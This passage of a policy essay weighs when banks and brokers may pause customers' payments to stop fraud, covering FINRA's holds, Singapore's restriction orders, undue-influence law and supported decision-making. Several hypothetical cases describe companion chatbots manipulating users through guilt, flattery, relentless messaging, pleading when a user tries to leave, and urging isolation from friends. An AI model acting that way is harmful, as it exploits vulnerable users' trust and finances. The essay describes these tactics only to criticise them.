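If all four are true, a bank may briefly stop an adult's payment even if hard paternalism is always wrong.

#### Whether deception makes a choice involuntary

Almost everyone sometimes acts on a false belief. A man may buy a car because the salesman exaggerated its fuel economy, and few people would want his bank to hold the payment. If any false belief made a choice involuntary, a bank could question many of its customers' purchases.

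But some false beliefs, unlike the car buyer's, defeat the whole purpose of an act. The Cardozo Clinic, which gives free legal help to lower-income investors, describes a 78-year-old woman from Brooklyn who sent more than $155,000 to a fake trading platform after a stranger befriended her on WhatsApp in her native language. The money included what she had saved over decades to support a daughter with disabilities. She wanted it to grow, so a bank that stopped the payment would have served her own aim.

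The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction using the example of a man about to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, others can restrain him without questioning his values. They can't do so if he is jumping because he thinks it's important to be spontaneous. Feinberg also required a choice to be more voluntary the greater and harder to reverse the possible harm. That would justify asking someone questions about her life savings but not about her groceries.

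#### Whether an outsider can tell

Critics of paternalism often argue that each person is the best judge of her own interests. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope counts this among the four strongest standard objections to hard paternalism. The objection also has some force against soft paternalism, because an outsider who can't judge a choice well will often stop the wrong people. Most fraud flags are false alarms, and firms sometimes persist in their mistakes. PIABA, the association of investors' lawyers, says its members have had cases in which firms froze accounts for more than 55 days on unreasonable suspicions, without an extension from a regulator or a court.

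The surveyor is the best judge of how much risk she wants to take in retirement, but not of whether a trading platform exists, since her broker may have seen other customers lose money to it. The broker would have no such advantage if she wanted to give $20,000 to a nephew who has never held a job. A trigger should therefore depend on evidence about the payee or about somebody else's influence over the customer, and never on the firm's opinion that the payment is foolish.

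Two of the organisations that wrote to FINRA about its January 2026 proposals asked it to spell out such evidence. The association of state securities regulators, NASAA (2026), wants examples of what supports a "reasonable belief", because firms might otherwise treat the same large or unusual payment differently. The Cardozo Clinic would go further and presume that a firm has grounds for a delay when a customer first pays a newly linked account, first pays an unrecognised recipient, or transfers more than a set share of the account's value. Any of these conditions would catch many honest customers, including anyone who has just changed banks. A firm could reasonably ask the customer about such a payment, but the conditions are poor grounds for holding it for several days.

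#### Whether a pause leaves the choice alone

A delay can have the same effect as a refusal. A buyer who must pay a deposit by Friday loses the flat if the bank releases her money on Monday. NASAA recalls that commenters in its 2015 consultation on its model law described bounced cheques, unpaid bills and disrupted medical care. Some older adults reported splitting their prescribed medicines or stopping them while they waited for money. Nobody counted how often this happened, but these are serious harms for a measure meant only to check a choice.

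Whether a pause is short therefore depends on when the customer needs to act as well as on how many days it lasts. Before placing a hold, a firm should ask when the customer needs the money and, if it can, finish its checks by then.

Staff also use the pause to try to change the customer's mind, so they are not neutral. That is acceptable if they offer reasons she can check, for example against the regulator's register of licensed firms. If they frightened her with invented statistics or told her her family would be ashamed, they would be manipulating her too.

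#### Whether the benefits outweigh the burden

Adding up dollars counts overriding a person's right to decide as one more cost. In an article also called *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin found two arguments in Mill against interference. The first is that interference tends to do more harm than good, which creates only a presumption against it. The second appeals to the absolute value of free choice, which a net benefit can't simply outweigh, though Dworkin thought even this argument permits some kinds of paternalism.

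The benefits and burdens also fall on different people, since honest customers wait so that victims keep their savings. One answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls contractualist, is to ask what everybody would agree to if properly informed. A customer who does not know whether a fraudster will deceive her next year would probably accept a day's wait a few times in her life in return for protection, but I doubt many people would accept a wait of 29 weeks.

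The people who get most of the false alarms have to agree to the arrangement too. The nurse in Leeds who sends money to Manila might reject one that suits most other customers, and telling her that the average burden is low would not answer her complaint. The bank would have to reduce *her* burden, for instance by giving her a direct line to someone who can clear an urgent payment the same day.

### Persuasion without lies

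When a chatbot tells a widower that he would be letting his late wife down again, there may be no false claim to correct. The argument so far assumes that the person has been deceived, so it needs either a broader account of what makes a choice involuntary or a narrower conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about what makes such influence manipulative. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide. This covers a companion app that learns when a user is loneliest and asks for money at those times. It fits the remark about the wife less well, because the widower may see that the chatbot is trying to make him feel guilty. That case better fits Robert Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), where a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions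 away from what the manipulator takes to be ideal, for example by making them feel guiltier than they have reason to. But a chatbot may have no view about how guilty the widower ought to feel, so one would have to use the standards of a fair adviser instead.

Flattery is often ordinary deception. If a chatbot tells a man that his invention is brilliant and he puts his savings into it, the praise may be false, and an engineer could tell him so. Attachment is harder to classify because the user's affection is real, and no one calls it involuntary when people spend money on those they love.

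Relentless argument is even harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot sends a man 200 messages in one night arguing that he should sell his house, and every argument is sound. If he agrees at three in the morning, he may be convinced or merely exhausted. A pause can help show which. If he still agrees after he has slept and heard the case against selling, the chatbot has persuaded him and nobody has grounds to stop him.

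#### What the law of undue influence adds

Courts have long dealt with influence that involves no lie. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined an English religious sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it her property. The sisterhood's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. After leaving, she sued to recover what remained. The Court of Appeal found no dishonesty by the head of the sisterhood, but most of the judges thought the gifts were open to challenge because she had made them under strong influence and without independent advice. She lost because she had waited about six years to sue. Lord Justice Lindley explained that the law was meant to save people from victimisation by others, not from their own folly.

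English law has a circuit breaker for wives who offer to guarantee their husbands' business debts. Under *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the bank should take precautions whether or not it suspects the husband of anything. It ordinarily asks a solicitor to confirm that they have explained the risks to the wife face to face, without her husband in the room. She can then sign if she wants to. A close relationship and a transaction that mostly benefits the other person are enough to require outside advice.

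California's more detailed definition of undue influence directs courts to consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the fairness of the result, and tactics such as affection, haste and secrecy. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence. In the widower's case, all four factors could suggest undue influence even if the chatbot said nothing false. He is grieving, the chatbot presents itself as a financial expert, it presses him to act tonight, and the new fund charges him more than the old one. A court would still have to decide whether the "influencer" can be the software or must be the company behind it.

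Undue influence therefore provides a broader first premise, that a choice is not fully voluntary if somebody has used trust or dependence to overcome the person's judgement. But this premise is harder for an outsider to apply. A bank can check whether a platform is registered, but to detect undue influence it might need to read months of conversation, and even courts with all the evidence find these cases difficult. A bank with weaker evidence should interrupt less. It could offer the widower an independent conversation before a large, irreversible payment, but it should not hold his money for weeks because it suspects that a chatbot has unduly influenced him.

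Restricting the persuader is often fairer than restricting the target. Mill asked whether society may restrain people who profit from encouraging others to harm themselves, such as the keepers of gambling houses. He saw "considerable force" in the arguments for doing so but declined to settle the matter. A ban on guilt-inducing replies to a user's goodbye would restrain a companion app while leaving the user free to stay. The ban would still be somewhat paternalistic, because users who like a clingy companion would lose that option, but they would lose much less than if someone locked their accounts.

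### Hard cases

#### The customer who has heard the warning

The surveyor still wants to pay after her broker explains the scam and her sister agrees with the broker. She has heard the warning but does not believe it, so she is closer to a traveller whose companion has told him that the official lies to everyone than to the traveller who knows that the bridge is unsafe.

The hold should not continue until she agrees with the firm, because then no customer could ever prove the firm wrong. Bill Singer, a securities lawyer who commented on FINRA's proposals, warns against treating an older customer's objection as proof of mental incapacity, and the same applies to treating it as proof of deception. The firm should have a limited time to show her its evidence, away from the man online and preferably with her sister present, and then it should release the money.

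Some victims will lose everything under this rule. The British woman who kept having her bank's blocks removed and lost £262,000 might be one of them. Soft paternalism can't prevent every such loss without becoming hard paternalism.

Stopping the money can also be justified without appealing to the victim's own good. Mill allowed the authorities to interfere with anyone evidently preparing to commit a crime. If the police have good evidence that the receiving account belongs to a thief, they can freeze it. They would be acting against the thief and protecting his other potential victims, whatever the surveyor believes. This justification requires evidence about the account, so it doesn't support a hold based only on her behaviour.

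#### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's police issue restriction orders against people whom nobody has managed to convince that they are being scammed. An order can be defended as soft paternalism for its first 30 days, because the fraudster is still supplying false information and the police need time to end his influence over the victim. That defence weakens with each extension, since by the fifth, officials and relatives have spent five months telling the victim what they believe is true.

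The legal test is whether a person will pay a scammer, so it would apply even to someone who said, "He may well be lying, but he is the only person who talks to me, and I would rather have him than the money." Overriding that choice would be hard paternalism. A better rule would require fresh evidence, each time the pause is extended, that the person still misunderstands the situation, and would have someone outside the police make the decision. Currently, the person can appeal only to the Commissioner of Police.

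#### The man who knows his companion is software

Suppose a man of 58 spends $1,500 a month on gifts and upgrades for a companion he knows to be software. He is using up his $40,000 in savings. Under the deception argument, nobody may stop him, because nobody has told him anything false.

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe asks whether a choice is mistaken by the person's own standards or only by an outsider's. If the man decided in January to keep $20,000 for his retirement, spending it would conflict with his own standard. If he has considered his retirement and would rather have the company, his choice is mistaken only by other people's standards, and many people spend as much on other pleasures, such as boats.

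His bank can't tell which of these is true. It could show him what he has spent so far this year and ask whether he would like a monthly limit, which helps him if he has lost track and takes only a few seconds if he has not. The app's conduct deserves closer attention than his. If it pleads with him whenever he tries to leave or stop paying, some of his spending may result from pressure he would reject on reflection. A regulator can forbid the pleading without deciding how much an artificial friend is worth.

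#### The woman who leaves her church

A woman talks to a chatbot about her faith every evening for a year and then leaves her church. Her pastor thinks the chatbot manipulated her. Her brother, who left the church years ago, thinks it gave her the first honest conversation she had ever had about religion.

No intermediary should pause this choice. Nobody could name a neutral outside contact, since both the pastor and the brother want a particular answer. A trigger for leaving a church but not for joining one would also take sides on religion. A useful check on any trigger that concerns beliefs is whether it would also fire if the person had changed her mind in the opposite direction.

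Even in *Allcard v Skinner*, the judges were deciding a dispute over the woman's property and did not try to decide whether her vows had been wise. A pause might be appropriate if the woman who left her church decided to sign her house over to an organisation the chatbot had recommended. The company could also reasonably stop its chatbot from urging her to cut off friends who disagree with her, without taking a position on her religion.

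#### The person who agreed in advance

In January the surveyor tells her broker to wait two days before any first payment of more than $20,000 and to call her sister. In June she wants to send $80,000 to the man online and says she has changed her mind about the wait.

There is a good case for honoring her earlier decision, because she made it calmly and her objection comes in the very situation she was guarding against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as acting without the person's consent, so on one reading the wait is not paternalistic. On another reading, she has withdrawn her consent, and she had no right in January to overrule what she wants in June.

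Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up all future use of his freedom. A customer who arranges a two-day wait with her broker gives up very little freedom, so the broker can fairly hold her to the wait and let her cancel the arrangement afterwards, on two days' notice. An instruction such as "never let me buy cryptocurrency, whatever I say later" should not bind her in the same way, because it has no end and she may learn something that gives her good reason to change her mind.

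A firm should also check that the customer really agreed to the pause. A box she ticked on page nine of an account form ten years ago is weak evidence of what she wanted. An annual reminder would give her consent more weight.

### Age thresholds and supported decisions

Under the version FINRA has sent to the SEC, a broker could hold a healthy customer's suspicious payment for up to ten business days if she is 64 and up to 145 if she is 65, even though turning 65 changes neither her judgement nor the evidence against the payee.

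The disability-rights movement has a well-developed objection to rules of this kind. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the treaty called on countries to replace guardianship and similar systems with supported decision-making, in which a person chooses people to help her understand her options and communicate her wishes but decides for herself. The committee accepted that people need protection from undue influence but insisted that they keep the right to take risks and make mistakes. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it, though some US states have their own laws on supported decision-making, the first passed by Texas in 2015.

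A hold is far milder than guardianship because it covers one payment at a time and does not take away legal capacity. But a 29-week hold based on age or impairment gives some adults less control over their money than others.

The best defence of the age limit is practical. InvestmentNews reports FINRA's argument that older people on fixed incomes have less time to recover from a loss. Adult protective services can investigate on their behalf, and a fixed age spares brokers from having to diagnose anyone. The last point has some weight, because a customer may well find a broker's amateur judgement that she is "slipping" more insulting than a rule based on her date of birth. Singer imagines a customer whose broker suspects cognitive decline. She denies it, produces medical evidence and demands her money, but has no quick way under the rules to prove the broker wrong. Singer somewhat overstates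 the danger, since Rule 2165 also requires suspected exploitation, but he is right that she lacks a remedy.

None of this justifies a much longer hold at 65. Older customers' larger losses are a reason to check their payments more closely, but age does not show whether a customer has understood a warning. A newly bereaved man of 50 may need more time than the surveyor. It would be fairer to start everyone with the same short hold and extend it only on evidence about the particular person.

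Supported decision-making would also change how a firm uses a trusted contact. At present the broker talks to the surveyor's sister about her. He could instead arrange a call with both of them, explain his evidence in plain language and leave the sisters to discuss it. The surveyor would get the same outside opinion but still make the decision herself. The firm would have to check that the supporter is not the fraudster, as with any trusted contact. If a customer with advanced dementia could not understand the payment even with help, a court would have to settle who should decide, because a pause could not.

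### The dispute over FINRA's proposals

The commenters on FINRA's January notice disagreed less about whether to interrupt customers than about how long the interruption should last:

| Commenter | A maximum of 145 business days | A short delay for all ages | What else it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASAA | Only if FINRA gives its evidence | Supports it | Detailed reasons and a person the customer can reach |
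| PIABA | No, 55 is enough | Five days, not ten | A duty to act on suspicion, and written notice |
| Cardozo Clinic | Yes | Supports five days | Limits that customers set, and some opt-outs |
| American Securities Association | Excessive in many cases | Five days, with short extensions if police ask | Partial holds and proportionate extensions |

The American Securities Association's warning about "months-long freezes" fairly describes what the longest holds would do to a customer who turned out to be right. In *ASA Releases Comments to FINRA on Protecting Seniors from Financial Fraud*, the group says it wants to preserve "investor autonomy and privacy". It represents regional financial firms, which would have to do the paperwork for long holds, but that interest does not make the objection wrong. Other industry groups disagreed, with SIFMA and FSI (2026) supporting 145-day holds.

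PIABA makes the sharpest objection, calling the 145-day limit "way too long" and saying that making customers wait because regulators and firms respond slowly is "an inversion of the principle of customer autonomy". Yet it also wants to *require* firms to hold a payment, or take some other protective step, when they reasonably suspect exploitation. These positions are consistent, because the duty would make firms step in and a short limit would keep them from holding the customer's money for long. PIABA's members also have an interest in the duty, since they represent investors against brokers and it would strengthen their clients' claims.

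The Cardozo Clinic supports 145 days because investigations can be slow, but its figures support a smaller increase. It cites a federal report in which the median adult protective services investigation took 36 days nationally, 72 in Kentucky and 113 in Washington State. If those are calendar days, the current limit of 55 business days, or about 77 calendar days, already covers the typical case nationally and in Kentucky. A typical case in Washington State would need one 30-day extension rather than three. Some cases would still run over, especially financial ones, which are often the slowest. An agency or a court can already extend the hold in those cases, which at least means an official has looked at them.

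FINRA says its filing respects customer autonomy, but on length it sided with the firms and groups that wanted more time.

### Tests for overreach

An outsider's claim to interrupt rests on evidence, so a pause goes too far when its trigger is broad or the firm can't name the facts behind it. Singer wants firms to report how many holds they place, how long each lasts and how many prove unfounded. Without those numbers, nobody can tell whether a trigger is narrow in practice.

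The default pause should be short because a conversation takes hours or days. The firm should have to justify any extra time with something it has learned or still has a realistic chance of learning, so an agency's failure to reply would not be enough.

A customer can't correct a mistaken pause unless she knows the reasons for it. NASAA suggests that a notice should identify the concern, such as a new destination for the money or an unfamiliar device, and that she should be able to reach the right person without waiting in a general call queue. It also asks why FINRA would require notice only of the first extension beyond 55 days, when later extensions affect her just as much.

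Automatic systems can start a pause, but a person should decide whether to continue it. The Cardozo Clinic wants algorithmic alerts to count as sufficient grounds for a pause, since online-only brokers may never speak to their customers. One of its clients, a young investor, lost much of his account through transactions from an unauthorised device, including a transfer at 3 a.m. Software should have stopped that transfer, but by mid-morning an employee could have phoned him before deciding whether to extend the pause.

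A protective pause remains soft paternalism only if the person keeps the right to proceed. Once an informed adult has heard the evidence and had a chance to talk to someone else, the firm should carry out her instruction. Until then, she needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the firm. Singer proposes an independent review within five business days of a dispute and a written decision within ten. That would work for a hold of several weeks, but a ten-day delay would end before the decision arrived. An appeal against a short delay would need an answer within a day or two.

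Singer would also release the money by default when the customer produces credible evidence, such as a medical certificate or coherent instructions. This is right if the firm doubts her capacity, but wrong if it suspects deception. A certificate shows only that her mind is sound, not that the trading platform is legitimate, and a victim who has been coached can still give coherent instructions.

Disclosure should go no further than the purpose requires. In *Whose Dime Is It Anyway* (2019), Nora McGuire cites a finding that adult children were involved in 47 per cent of cases of financial exploitation of older people. This figure covers only known cases, but it is a strong reason not to tell the whole family. A contact can ask the surveyor about a suspicious payment without learning her balance.

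Finally, a firm should get consent beforehand where it can. The Cardozo Clinic would let customers set their own thresholds and opt out of safeguards above a basic minimum. This would also let people who resent being questioned reduce how often it happens. Like the cancellation of an advance agreement, an opt-out should take effect only after a delay.

These tests matter more as a pause gets longer. A 30-second pause on a phone doesn't need review by an independent tribunal, but a firm that wants to hold someone's savings for months should meet all of the tests.

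#### Two measures against the tests

FINRA's proposed delay for customers of any age stops a payment, while ChatGPT's Trusted Contact sends an alert and stops nothing:

| Test | FINRA's short delay | ChatGPT's Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Reasonable belief of fraud, but few examples | A serious concern about suicide or self-harm |
| Short default | Up to ten business days | No pause |
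| Reasons | Within two business days | A warning before staff review |
| Human review | By the firm's own staff | By trained staff at OpenAI |
| Right to proceed | Yes, unless an authority extends the delay | The user can keep typing |
| Appeal | No fast independent review in the January draft | None described |
| Minimal disclosure | The trusted contact hears about the delay | The contact learns only the general reason |
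| Prior consent | To the contact, but not to the delay | To the whole arrangement |

The short delay passes the most important test because the customer normally makes the final decision. But a single ten-day delay is hard to defend. FINRA could allow five days, then five more only if a supervisor records what the firm still needs to find out. It could also let a healthy 40-year-old man decide whether the firm may tell his mother, whom he named as a contact when he was 25, about his cryptocurrency purchase before speaking to him.

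Trusted Contact does well partly because it does less. No appeal could repair its most serious harm, since a brother who has read that self-harm came up can't unlearn it. The warning and the human review therefore have to prevent mistakes before the message is sent. The user can presumably also protect his privacy by removing his brother as soon as he sees the warning. A version for fraud would need a waiting period before a contact is removed, and OpenAI should ask the surveyor to agree to that delay when she names her sister, months before anyone tells her to switch the feature off.
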